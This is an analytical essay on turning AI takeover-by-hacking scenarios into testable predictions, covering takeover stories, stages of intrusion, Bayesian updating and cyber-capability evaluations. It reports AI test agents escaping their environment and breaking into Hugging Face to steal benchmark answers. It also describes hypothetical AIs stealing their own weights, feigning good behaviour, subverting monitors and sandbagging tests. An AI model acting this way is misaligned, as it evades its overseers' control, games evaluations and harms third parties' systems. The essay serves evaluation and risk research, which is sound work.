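# Testing AI takeover scenarios that depend on hacking: which measurable predictions would support or weaken them

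## Takeover by hacking, and the complaint that the hacking goes unexplained

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one AI system, or many acting together, gains control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Researchers who worry about this mostly have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some of them have written accounts of how a takeover might happen, called "takeover stories" here, which range from a paragraph to a book in length.

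A program runs on computers that belong to somebody else, so anyone who writes a takeover story has to explain how the program gets computers, money or machinery of its own. A common answer is hacking, which means gaining access to a computer system, or control over it, without the owner's permission. AI systems already hack, sometimes without being asked. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reported Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. Critics complain that takeover stories skip most of the steps between a hack like that and control of the world.

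### What the AI hacks, story by story

The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: hacking, strategy, social manipulation, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the uses of hacking as stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control. The takeover has four phases. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself; the AI takes over that work and acquires whatever superpowers it lacks; it prepares in secret, feigning good behaviour and escaping if it needs to; and finally it acts in the open. The outline omits which systems the AI enters and how. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it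 substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI with the hacking superpower can, by definition, beat all the world's security staff put together. Whether any AI will ever meet that standard is an open question.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* tries to show that AIs could take over without superintelligence. It assumes only an AI that can do what a remote worker can do. Karnofsky estimates that the company that trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. The copies need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place with servers that humans cannot simply switch off. They could get one by finding security holes in their own company's servers and creating lasting "fakery", so that managers see profitable work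 while the AIs use the server farm as a base. Later the AIs might hack into computers worldwide until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. Karnofsky writes in a parenthesis that security holes are not his topic, but that his general impression is that they are widespread. Hacking is useful but not essential in his account, because the AIs have other routes, such as recruiting human allies to rent servers for them.

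Hacking plays a larger role in a set of vignettes about a hypothetical successor to GPT-4, trained in 2030. In one, a user tells the model to collect every fact it can find in physics and leaves it running for weeks. To work faster, the model breaks into machines with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) and starts thousands of copies of itself. It then hacks surveillance cameras and messaging servers, and eventually disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems so that nobody can stop it. In another vignette, a government launches an AI-driven cyberattack on a single target, but the copies spread beyond it and people permanently lose the use of their digital devices. The vignettes give unusually specific quantities of hardware, and the AI avoids the largest data centres because they have strong security and monitoring. There is much less detail about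 the software flaws the model exploits, beyond that it has a large stock of them after thinking for a week.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. Hacking plays a fairly small part in the story, so evidence about break-ins bears on it only weakly. The company's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 could break into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, though how well it would fare as the weeks went by is "unknown and in doubt". Agent-2 never tries this. A later, misaligned model, Agent-4, also stays in its data centre, because Kokotajlo and colleagues judge that escaping would do it more harm than good, partly because it would eventually be discovered. It doesn't need to break in anywhere, since OpenBrain has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. In the ending where humanity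 loses, Agent-4's successor gains power mostly by being useful. It advises officials, wins over the oversight committee and runs a military build-up. The scenario does include some hacking. A footnote says it is "more than likely" that Agent-4 could find exploits in the servers it runs on, and by 2028 the AIs have completely subverted the monitoring system, though *AI 2027* does not describe how.

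The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a story about an AI named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the company Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks begin to coordinate. Sable then steals its own weights, the eight-terabyte file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and gains the use of 2,000 GPUs. The guide gives these exact amounts but leaves the methods open. The theft happens through "one of several possible methods": corporate spies, a hack, or data hidden in legitimate file transfers. The GPUs come from some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity.

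### Hacking as a plot device

Critics object that a hack in these stories works like a plot device, giving the AI something the author needs it to have. The objection combines three complaints, about mechanism, defenders and elasticity, and each could be right or wrong independently of the others.

To a security engineer, "it hacks into the servers" is too vague to assess because it leaves out the mechanism. The engineer would need to know which machine is attacked, what software it runs, whether an outsider can reach it from the internet, whether it will execute code that an outsider sends, where its logs (the automatic records of what happens on it) go, and who reads them. These details matter because an attack that works on one machine may do nothing to another. An office computer with a web browser gives an intruder many openings, while a controller that runs fixed code from read-only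 memory and accepts only a few kinds of message gives very few.

AI systems plainly can hack, so this complaint no longer works as an argument that they can't. It is still a strong objection to how much the scenario assumes hacking could achieve. Karnofsky's impression that security holes are widespread makes it believable that capable AIs would get into many companies' servers, but it is weak support for the later step, in which they disable or control most of the world's equipment.

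Some takeover stories also omit the defenders. Real networks have owners who read alerts, cancel stolen passwords, disconnect machines and restore them from backups, and a story that goes straight from "the AI breaks in" to "the AI controls the servers" leaves them out. *AI 2027* includes defenders. A monitoring program detects Chinese spies stealing Agent-2, though too late, and American cyberattacks do little damage to the Chinese project because its engineers have cut the outside connections and divided the network internally. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the defenders later drop out of the plot because the company hands the defence to the AI it should be defending against. Karnofsky gives two conditions, either of which could fail. His hidden AIs might seize human weapons if they greatly outnumber the people working on cybersecurity and can coordinate with the AIs that "help"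 those people.

Defenders matter more when a failed attempt has worse consequences for the attacker. A criminal gang that fails to break into one firm can try another, but an AI caught by its developer may lose the hardware it runs on. Suppose an intrusion takes twenty steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery. The chance of finishing undetected is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that an intruder with only a small chance of being caught at each step can still be likely to be caught before it finishes.

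The elasticity complaint is that no observation could count against the story. If an AI fails a hacking test, a believer can answer that a smarter one would pass. The believer can also say that an AI will find new flaws if software makers fix the old ones, and that a better AI would have hidden if defenders catch this one. The story's details can also be changed freely, which adds to the suspicion. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video retelling of the book, explains that the video makers replaced much of Sable's design. Their Sable reasons in tokens (the chunks of text that current language models process), runs as many separate copies rather than as one unified mind, and retrains its own weights. They took the change as a sign that risky scenarios don't need a great breakthrough in architecture.

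They have a point, since takeover is more likely if there are several ways to achieve it. But this also makes the story hard to test. Suppose there are three independent routes to takeover, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, about 66 per cent. If a test then shows conclusively that one route is closed, the total falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. So evidence about hacking can count against a story with several routes, but each finding lowers the total only partly, and the total returns to 66 per cent if the author then adds a fourth route that is as likely to work as the closed one. This flexibility is a fault more in how people state the claim than in the claim itself, and they can fix it by saying in advance what would count as failure.

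### The stronger player

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for a mechanism with a chess analogy. On the book's website, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they observe that a person playing the chess program Stockfish 17 cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The title of the book's chapter on a fight between AI and humanity, "We'd Lose" (given in *Resources for Chapter 6* on the same site), is likewise a prediction of the outcome but not of the steps leading to it.

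A forecast of takeover by hacking doesn't have to name the exact exploit. Nobody in 2026 can list the flaws an AI will use in 2030, if only because software makers would fix any flaw on the list. If an attacker has a strong enough record of breaking into systems, a forecaster can reasonably predict that it will get in without saying how.

The analogy with Stockfish is weaker, though, because a future AI has no comparable track record in hacking. People trust Stockfish to win because it has played an enormous number of games under fixed rules, with published results. Calling a future AI the stronger hacker assumes a rating that someone still has to measure against networks with defenders.

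Chess also begins with equal armies. If one side starts with a handicap, the result depends on how large the handicap is relative to the gap in skill. A good engine without its queen will still beat a beginner, so *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in arguing that even play beyond all human ability cannot make up for a missing queen. The post adds that AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, revealed no attacks that cannot be defended. In computer security, both sides have handicaps. The intruder faces defenders who own the hardware and can shut it down, while the defenders must guard thousands of entrances when the intruder needs only one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the starting position matters, granting in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*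 that a radical improvement in the internet's cybersecurity would make it harder for AIs to hide code.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, questions its assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. A supercomputer might be to a human as a human is to a mouse, but Davis asks, in a passage that *Superintelligence 8* reproduces, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An AI could hack better than humans and still fail to take over.

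### What an intrusion consists of

A "hack" involves a sequence of quite different tasks, most of which appear in a case from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to ExploitGym, a hacking test. Pueyo's *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* retells the episode for general readers.

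An intruder first needs a foothold, a machine or account that it controls inside the target network. At Hugging Face the agent came in with a dataset, much as a virus comes in with a downloaded document. Getting a foothold often takes an exploit, a working method of using a software flaw to do something the owner did not permit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and an n-day is one that has been disclosed but that some users have not fixed.

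A foothold may be of little use by itself, because computers restrict what each program and account can do. The permissions that a program or account has are called its privileges, and an intruder usually wants higher ones. As Pueyo tells it, the agent went from infecting one program to infecting an entire machine. There it collected credentials, the passwords and keys that one machine uses to prove its identity to another.

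An intruder with credentials can move from one compromised machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. The agents had done this earlier, on their way out of the test. They moved through internal networks, gaining credentials as they went, until they found a machine with internet access.

These agents did all this to get the solutions to a test. In the takeover stories, the objective is a weights file, a hall of GPUs, a bank balance or a power grid. An end-to-end intrusion is one in which the attacker goes from first contact with a network to its stated objective without human help.

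Persistence means arranging to keep access after a restart, a password change or the discovery of one way in. An intruder needs very little persistence just to copy a file, but an AI would need it for months or years to keep running on a company's servers while using faked information to hide what it is doing.

Defenders can detect an intrusion at any point. Detection triggers incident response, in which people or software contain the intrusion, remove the intruder and restore the systems. Dwell time is how long the intruder keeps its access before removal.

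### Four abilities to measure

For the purpose of testing takeover stories, the hacking step divides into four abilities, and each has a quantity that observers can measure.

- Breaking into a network unaided. The quantity is the share of attempts that end in a complete end-to-end intrusion.
- Exploiting hardened targets quickly. A hardened target is a system whose owners install fixes, configure it to resist attack and surround it with several layers of defence. Here the measure is how many such systems yield, and how many hours or days each one takes.
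- Keeping access while defenders respond, which observers can measure as dwell time against people who are actively looking for the intruder.
- Spreading across many different networks. What counts is the number of separately owned and differently built networks that the AI holds at the same time.

The stories differ widely in how much they depend on each of these abilities. If Sable takes its weights by hacking, it needs one intrusion at one well-guarded company and must then go unnoticed for a long time on 2,000 GPUs. Karnofsky's fakery depends on keeping access. His later step, in which the AIs disable or control most other people's equipment, requires spread on a worldwide scale. So does the vignette in which people lose all their devices, where the AI must also take over every replacement people build. Agent-4 needs hardly any of the four abilities, because its owners gave it access.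 An AI could also be excellent at one of these abilities and poor at another, so a high success rate on single networks is weak evidence that the same system could hold ten thousand of them while their owners fight back.

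## How to turn a takeover story into predictions that can fail

Nobody can run a takeover as an experiment, but most takeover stories imply smaller claims that people can check. To test a story this way, a researcher extracts a claim, lists what must be true for it to hold, and writes each condition as a prediction precise enough that a believer and a sceptic would agree on whether it came true. Such a prediction, called an operational definition, names a test, a measured quantity and a threshold.

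### Seven fields for one vague sentence

In several of the stories, the AI hacks into data centres and copies itself. The copying matters because copies on other people's hardware would survive if the developer switched off the original. So the claim to extract is a little stronger: the AI can keep working copies of itself running on machines that its developer does not control and whose owners have not agreed to host them.

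To find the conditions, ask of each candidate whether the claim could still hold if that candidate were false. The ability to find zero-days drops out, since an old password might get the AI in just as well. These remain:

- The AI can get its weights out of the developer's network, or somebody has already put them elsewhere.
- It can break into the network of a company that runs a data centre.
- It can take control of enough suitable chips there and get a copy working on them.
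- The copy keeps running while the company's staff look for the cause of the missing capacity.
- The AI can repeat this at enough separate companies that a clean-up at one of them does not finish it.

An AI with money or human allies could also rent the machines. If a story allows that, the AI doesn't need to break in, and a forecaster should say so before seeing any results.

The next table combines three of the conditions (breaking in, getting a copy working and keeping it running) into one prediction with seven fields. The numbers are invented, and someone with a different story would choose others.

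| Field | What to write down | Entry for the data-centre example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which systems, and how well protected | A company that rents out at least 1,000 GPUs and has installed every security fix more than 30 days old |
| Defender | Who is watching, and what they may do | The company's usual security staff, on duty day and night, without warning of the test and free to disconnect or rebuild any machine |
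| Starting access | What the AI has at the outset | An internet connection and the company's name, with no password or customer account |
| Human help | What people do after the start | Nothing beyond the opening instruction |
| Budget | Time and money | 30 days to get in, and $100,000 of computing |
| Success rate | How often, and what counts as success | At 3 or more of 10 companies, a copy is still running on at least 100 GPUs 14 days after it started |
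| Date | When the prediction expires | 31 December 2028 |

"Data centre" can mean a few neglected servers at a small firm or a guarded building full of AI chips, and a forecaster who doesn't specify the target can count a break-in at the small firm as a success. The prediction also needs to describe the defender separately, because a well-configured network is much easier to stay in when nobody is watching it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, specified both when it concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody had gained access to them.

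A prediction about hacking needs to specify what access the AI starts with. In late 2026, two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. But Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake had let the models reach internal systems from the beginning, though without any login. Two people who had bet on whether "an AI breaks in from outside" would disagree about whether this result counted.

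Human help is easy to overlook, for instance when a researcher restarts a crashed tool or tells the model which of its ideas to drop. The budget is needed because otherwise a supporter of the scenario can always explain a failure by saying the AI needed another week.

A small test can check a success rate of three in ten. A system that succeeds 30 per cent of the time will fail ten times running only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7^10), so ten failures would be good evidence against that rate. But a patient AI with a thousand possible targets might manage with a success rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, ten trials would show no success about 90 per cent of the time, and testers would need about 300 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Whether a 1 per cent rate is any use to the AI depends on how much each failure sets it back, which depends on the defender.

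A company's managers could agree to such a test without telling their security staff, and a harmless file of the right size could stand in for the weights. Real incidents can also settle predictions, but investigators often cannot determine how much a human helped or how many earlier attempts failed.

### How far a result should move belief

A prediction that comes true may only weakly support the takeover story, because people who reject the story may have expected the same result. For example, they might believe that AI is an ordinary technology, and that criminals and spies will misuse it but defenders will be able to keep up. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the takeover story is true, divided by its probability if the rival view is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the story against the rival view by this ratio gives the updated odds.

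The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose someone gives the takeover story a 10 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. The predicted result is that an AI breaks into a well-run company network unaided. This has a probability of 0.9 if the story is true and 0.6 if the rival is true, since AI could become good at hacking in either case. If the result occurs, the odds are multiplied by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the chance that the story is true rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. If it does not occur, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the chance falls from 10 to about 3 per cent.

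| Illustrative result | Probability under the takeover story | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI breaks into a well-run network unaided | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14 per cent |
| No AI manages this by the date | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | about 3 per cent |
| A copy survives for months although its unwilling hosts know of it and try to remove it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40 per cent |
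| No copy survives in this way by the date | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | about 5 per cent |

Testing a necessary condition can weaken a story much more than it can support it. If a takeover story requires AI to be able to break into networks, the story gives that ability a probability close to 1. The likelihood ratio for a success therefore can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that the rival account gives the same ability. If that probability is 0.6, the ratio is at most 1.67, which would raise the story's probability from 10 per cent to just under 16 per cent. A failure has no such limit, and a clear enough one can reduce the story's probability to nearly zero. People who become much more worried about takeover every time a model passes a hacking test are overreacting, because that result was also likely under the rival account.

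A result strongly supports the takeover story only if it would be unlikely under the rival account. The surviving copy in the table meets this condition, because ordinary technologies do not usually withstand months of determined removal. Not seeing a surviving copy weakens the story less than not seeing a successful break-in, since a takeover might happen without a public episode of that kind first.

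Several passes by the same model are not independent evidence either. Once a model has broken into one well-run network, it is likely to break into similar ones whichever view is correct, so the later likelihood ratios are close to 1. Treating five results with a ratio of 1.5 each as independent would wrongly raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 46 per cent.

A missed deadline counts less against a story if its author gave the event a lower chance of happening by then. Suppose a story is set in 2035, and its author gives the break-in only a 0.5 chance of happening by 2028, against 0.3 under the rival account. If the break-in hasn't happened by 2028, a 10 per cent probability for the story falls to about 7 per cent. The author can fairly reply that "it will happen later" if they gave the lower probability in advance. If they didn't, they are stretching the story to fit the result, which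 is what critics complain about.

### Thresholds and scoreboards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold much like a condition from a takeover story. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI says it worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

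The threshold properly specifies one of the seven fields, human help, and describes the target only with adjectives. It omits the defender, the starting access, the budget and the success rate. It needs no date, because it is meant to trigger precautions whenever a model crosses it. "Many" could mean three web browsers or thirty makes of industrial controller. "Hardened" could mean that the software is up to date, or that a team is also guarding it. The next level down, "High", covers attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says High includes zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". The line between the levels therefore depends partly on how much harder it is to attack a hardened system than a well-defended one. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and said the Critical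 one sounded extremely high.

A model met it within seventeen months. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra had reached that level. The evidence included scores on exploit benchmarks and a set of expert-led tests. In those tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them so that opening a file was enough to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

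These results are strong evidence that Astra can produce zero-day exploits in well-protected software. They are weaker evidence about "many" systems, since the announcement gives no threshold for "many". It was also unclear whether the test target counted as "hardened". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the browser version tested turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. Astra took 29 hours to break that version and another 12 to adapt the attack to the public release. The mistake made little difference to the conclusion here, but with a weaker model it could have changed the verdict. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, records that the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest class, "Elite".

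OpenAI wrote the threshold and also decided that its own model had crossed it. Even if the decision was right, the "Critical" designation should raise confidence in the takeover story only modestly, because AI that writes good exploits is likely under both that story and its rival. The designation also doesn't cover the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources. The 2025 framework puts that ability in a separate "research category", because OpenAI did not think its account of the danger was mature enough to track formally. A model can therefore be Critical in cybersecurity without any finding about whether it could keep a copy of itself running.

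TakeOverBench starts instead with four takeover scenarios. It links each to the capabilities it requires and tracks progress on those capabilities with public benchmarks. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two groups that campaign about the risks of advanced AI, launched the website in January 2026. According to *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, it builds on a 2023 research paper's list of nine dangerous capabilities, which includes cyber-offence, deception, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation.

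That completes the first two steps of the procedure, which most takeover stories skip. TakeOverBench gets the third step wrong. Its *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that such scenarios "become possible" once AIs have the listed capabilities, but it gives no score at which an AI counts as having a capability. No event could refute the claim either, because a scenario that never happens may still have been possible.

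TakeOverBench also uses only one benchmark, CyBench, to measure cyber-offence, although its definition includes finding flaws, writing exploits, making good decisions after getting in, evading detection and planting bugs for later use. In April 2026 the best score shown was 55 per cent, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there had been no update for six months, though the site does display the age of each score.

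### What a failed test proves

A test can weaken a takeover story most by targeting the step where the attacker is most likely to fail. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call such a step a bottleneck in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They studied more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, from phishing to zero-day attacks. After dividing each attack into stages, they used incident records and expert estimates to find the stages that demand the most resources from attackers. They then selected 50 unpublished challenges to test AI on those stages.

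Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It scored highest on operational security, which includes avoiding detection (40 per cent), and lowest on exploiting flaws (about 6 per cent). They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They had limited it to 30 commands per challenge, which may partly explain the low score. Models have improved enormously since then, so the method is now more useful than the result.

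The framework assesses how much cheaper AI makes attacks for today's attackers. A takeover story has different bottlenecks. For example, an AI running on stolen hardware has to hide a hundred busy GPUs from the company that pays the electricity bill, while a ransomware gang does not. If we analysed the bottlenecks in the data-centre example, we would probably test mainly whether the AI can stay hidden and survive attempts to remove it, and less whether it can get in.

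Developers have also used a model's failure on tests to argue that it is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes one version, the "inability argument", which is the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

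*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for hacking. It starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this claim into risk models, each with an attacker, a kind of harm and a target, and picks the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones. In the paper's example, the model would help someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer can't test this on real infrastructure, so it uses proxy tasks in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. If the non-expert still scores below a security apprentice when using the model, the developer infers that the model could not help much with the real attack.

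Failing a test shows that a model lacks a capability only if a capable model would have passed. Goemans and colleagues list ways this inference can fail, which they call defeaters. The testers may have put too little effort into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out what a model can do. The model may have underperformed on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models. The developer may have picked tasks its model happens to be bad at. An AI may also invent a kind of attack that nobody has thought to test.

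A failure on the proxy tasks is weaker evidence of safety when testers elicit the model's abilities poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an even chance of being dangerous and that a harmless model would fail the tasks 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the chance of danger from 50 to 5 per cent. If poor prompting raises a dangerous model's failure rate to 40 per cent, a failure lowers the chance of danger only to about 30 per cent.

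The proxy tasks are deliberately easier than real attacks, so a model that fails them is unlikely to succeed at a real attack. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model could carry out a real attack, which readers of test results often forget once models begin to pass. After Zero Energy was beaten, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

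The template covers AI that helps human attackers. Goemans and colleagues considered the ability to attack on its own initiative speculative and left it to future research. Arguing that an AI is unable to take over would therefore require new risk models in which the AI is the attacker and the harm is its lasting control of hardware. Failed break-ins can no longer support such an argument for the strongest AI models, and OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relied on safeguards.

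### Cyber time horizons

A cyber time horizon measures the length of hacking task an AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute calculates it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its self-contained tasks, such as working out how a program behaves or exploiting a flaw in a website, and used estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what newer models can do.

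In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The revision makes a large difference to any extrapolation. Over two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours if it doubled every eight months, and to about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. These are increases of 8 times and about 34 times. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a study by Lyptus Research found doubling times of the same order, 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.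 The best models in that study had a horizon of about three hours, but at a 50 per cent success rate, so the figure is not directly comparable with AISI's.

AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure models' time horizons. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When AISI removed the token cap, models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a horizon.

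Even with longer tasks, a horizon in hours would not be a takeover prediction. It specifies a budget and a success rate, but the tests use practice systems with no defenders. A failed attempt there has no consequences for the model, whereas on a real network it might set off an alarm that ends the whole operation. Length is also a poor guide to the kind of difficulty that matters for takeover. A task can take an expert 12 hours because the code is hard to understand, while keeping a copy of the model hidden for a year may take little skilled work on most days and depend on nobody noticing. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will cross any particular threshold, or how these abilities will carry over to real systems with defenders.

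A horizon still helps in choosing the date field. If a forecaster thinks a step would take an expert 40 hours, the trend gives a rough idea of when an AI might first manage it without opposition. If a model still failed at that step long after that date, the failure would be evidence against the story's timetable.

### Forecasts with dates

AISI published a forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and the forecast failed, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported. Many official forecasts are less likely to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an NCSC prediction that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective and efficient, where "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 100 per cent. Better phishing emails alone would make that true. The prediction has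 a probability near 1 under both the takeover story and its rival, so its coming true should not change anyone's view of which is right.

ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* reports a bolder forecast, that a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" is unlikely before 2027. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them to, so whether the forecast fails may depend on what counts as "advanced", which it doesn't define. The word "unlikely" also makes the forecast hard to refute, because something given a 20 per cent chance should still happen one time in five.

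After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC issued two more forecasts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes Haigh as calling it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Because the forecast doesn't specify the share, even one network in a million would count. A prediction that the models would compromise the networks of at least 20 of 200 consenting companies could be proved wrong.

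Haigh's other forecast is more definite. He expects open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, to "likely" match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. He bases this on AISI findings that open models lag the best closed ones by four to six months. AISI's published study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gives a lag of four to seven months for two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Counting from Astra's designation in September 2026, a lag of four to seven months would end between January and April 2027, so the forecast allows for a much longer lag.

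*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It describes a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026 that compared an open-weight model with the leading closed ones on 41 exploitation tasks. The open model never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which was the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The average lag over many tasks can be much shorter than the lag on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that made Astra Critical.

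The word "comparable" needs replacing. A workable prediction would be that, by 31 December 2027, an open-weight model will solve Zero Energy in at least half of its runs, with no human help and the same budget that GPT-6 Astra had. The forecaster should specify the current version of the network, because AISI plans to correct the starting-access mistake in later versions.

If that comes true, the likelihood ratio will be close to 1, because the ordinary-technology view also predicts cheap copies of a powerful tool. The result would still change which parts of the data-centre claim remain in doubt. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that people can easily bypass the safeguards on open models because no one controls access to them. An open-weight model also would not need to smuggle its weights out of a developer's network, since they are already on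 other people's computers. The claim would then depend on the remaining conditions, from breaking in to surviving a clean-up.

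## Breaking into a network from start to finish without human help

Each step of an intrusion depends on the ones before it, so a model can be good at every step and still usually fail to finish. Taking over AISI's best-known simulated company network requires 32 steps. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and a single mistake ends the attempt, it finishes about 52 per cent of the time (0.98^32). At 95 per cent per step, it finishes about 19 per cent of the time. These two models would score nearly the same on a test of single steps, although one completes the attack almost three times as often as the other.

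In real attacks, though, an intruder who makes a mistake can often try again. If the 95 per cent model detects and repairs four out of five of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 99 per cent per step, and it finishes about 72 per cent of the time. So an agent that corrects itself well can succeed more often than one that makes fewer mistakes but never detects them. Retrying only works if the agent has time and money left and the mistake hasn't alerted anyone.

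Some mistakes are also harder to repair than the arithmetic assumes. *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test built by the security company Irregular, reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix problems they caused. One cause is that the model's beliefs about the network stop matching its real state. A wrong belief at step 6 can spoil every later step up to step 20, and the model has no reason to go back and check it.

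In 2025, AI hackers were still clearly weak at carrying out a whole attack on their own. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a contest that the training company Hack The Box held that April. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, but humans far outperformed them on the final challenges, which had several steps. The figures come from a company launching a product for testing AI agents, though the pattern is what one would expect from agents that handle single steps well but struggle to link them together.

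### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has published the longest series of results on whole attacks. It began with two cyber ranges, which AISI describes as networks that experts built with a sequence of flaws, where the attacker starts with network access. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from the first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower has seven steps and, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that operates pumps and valves.

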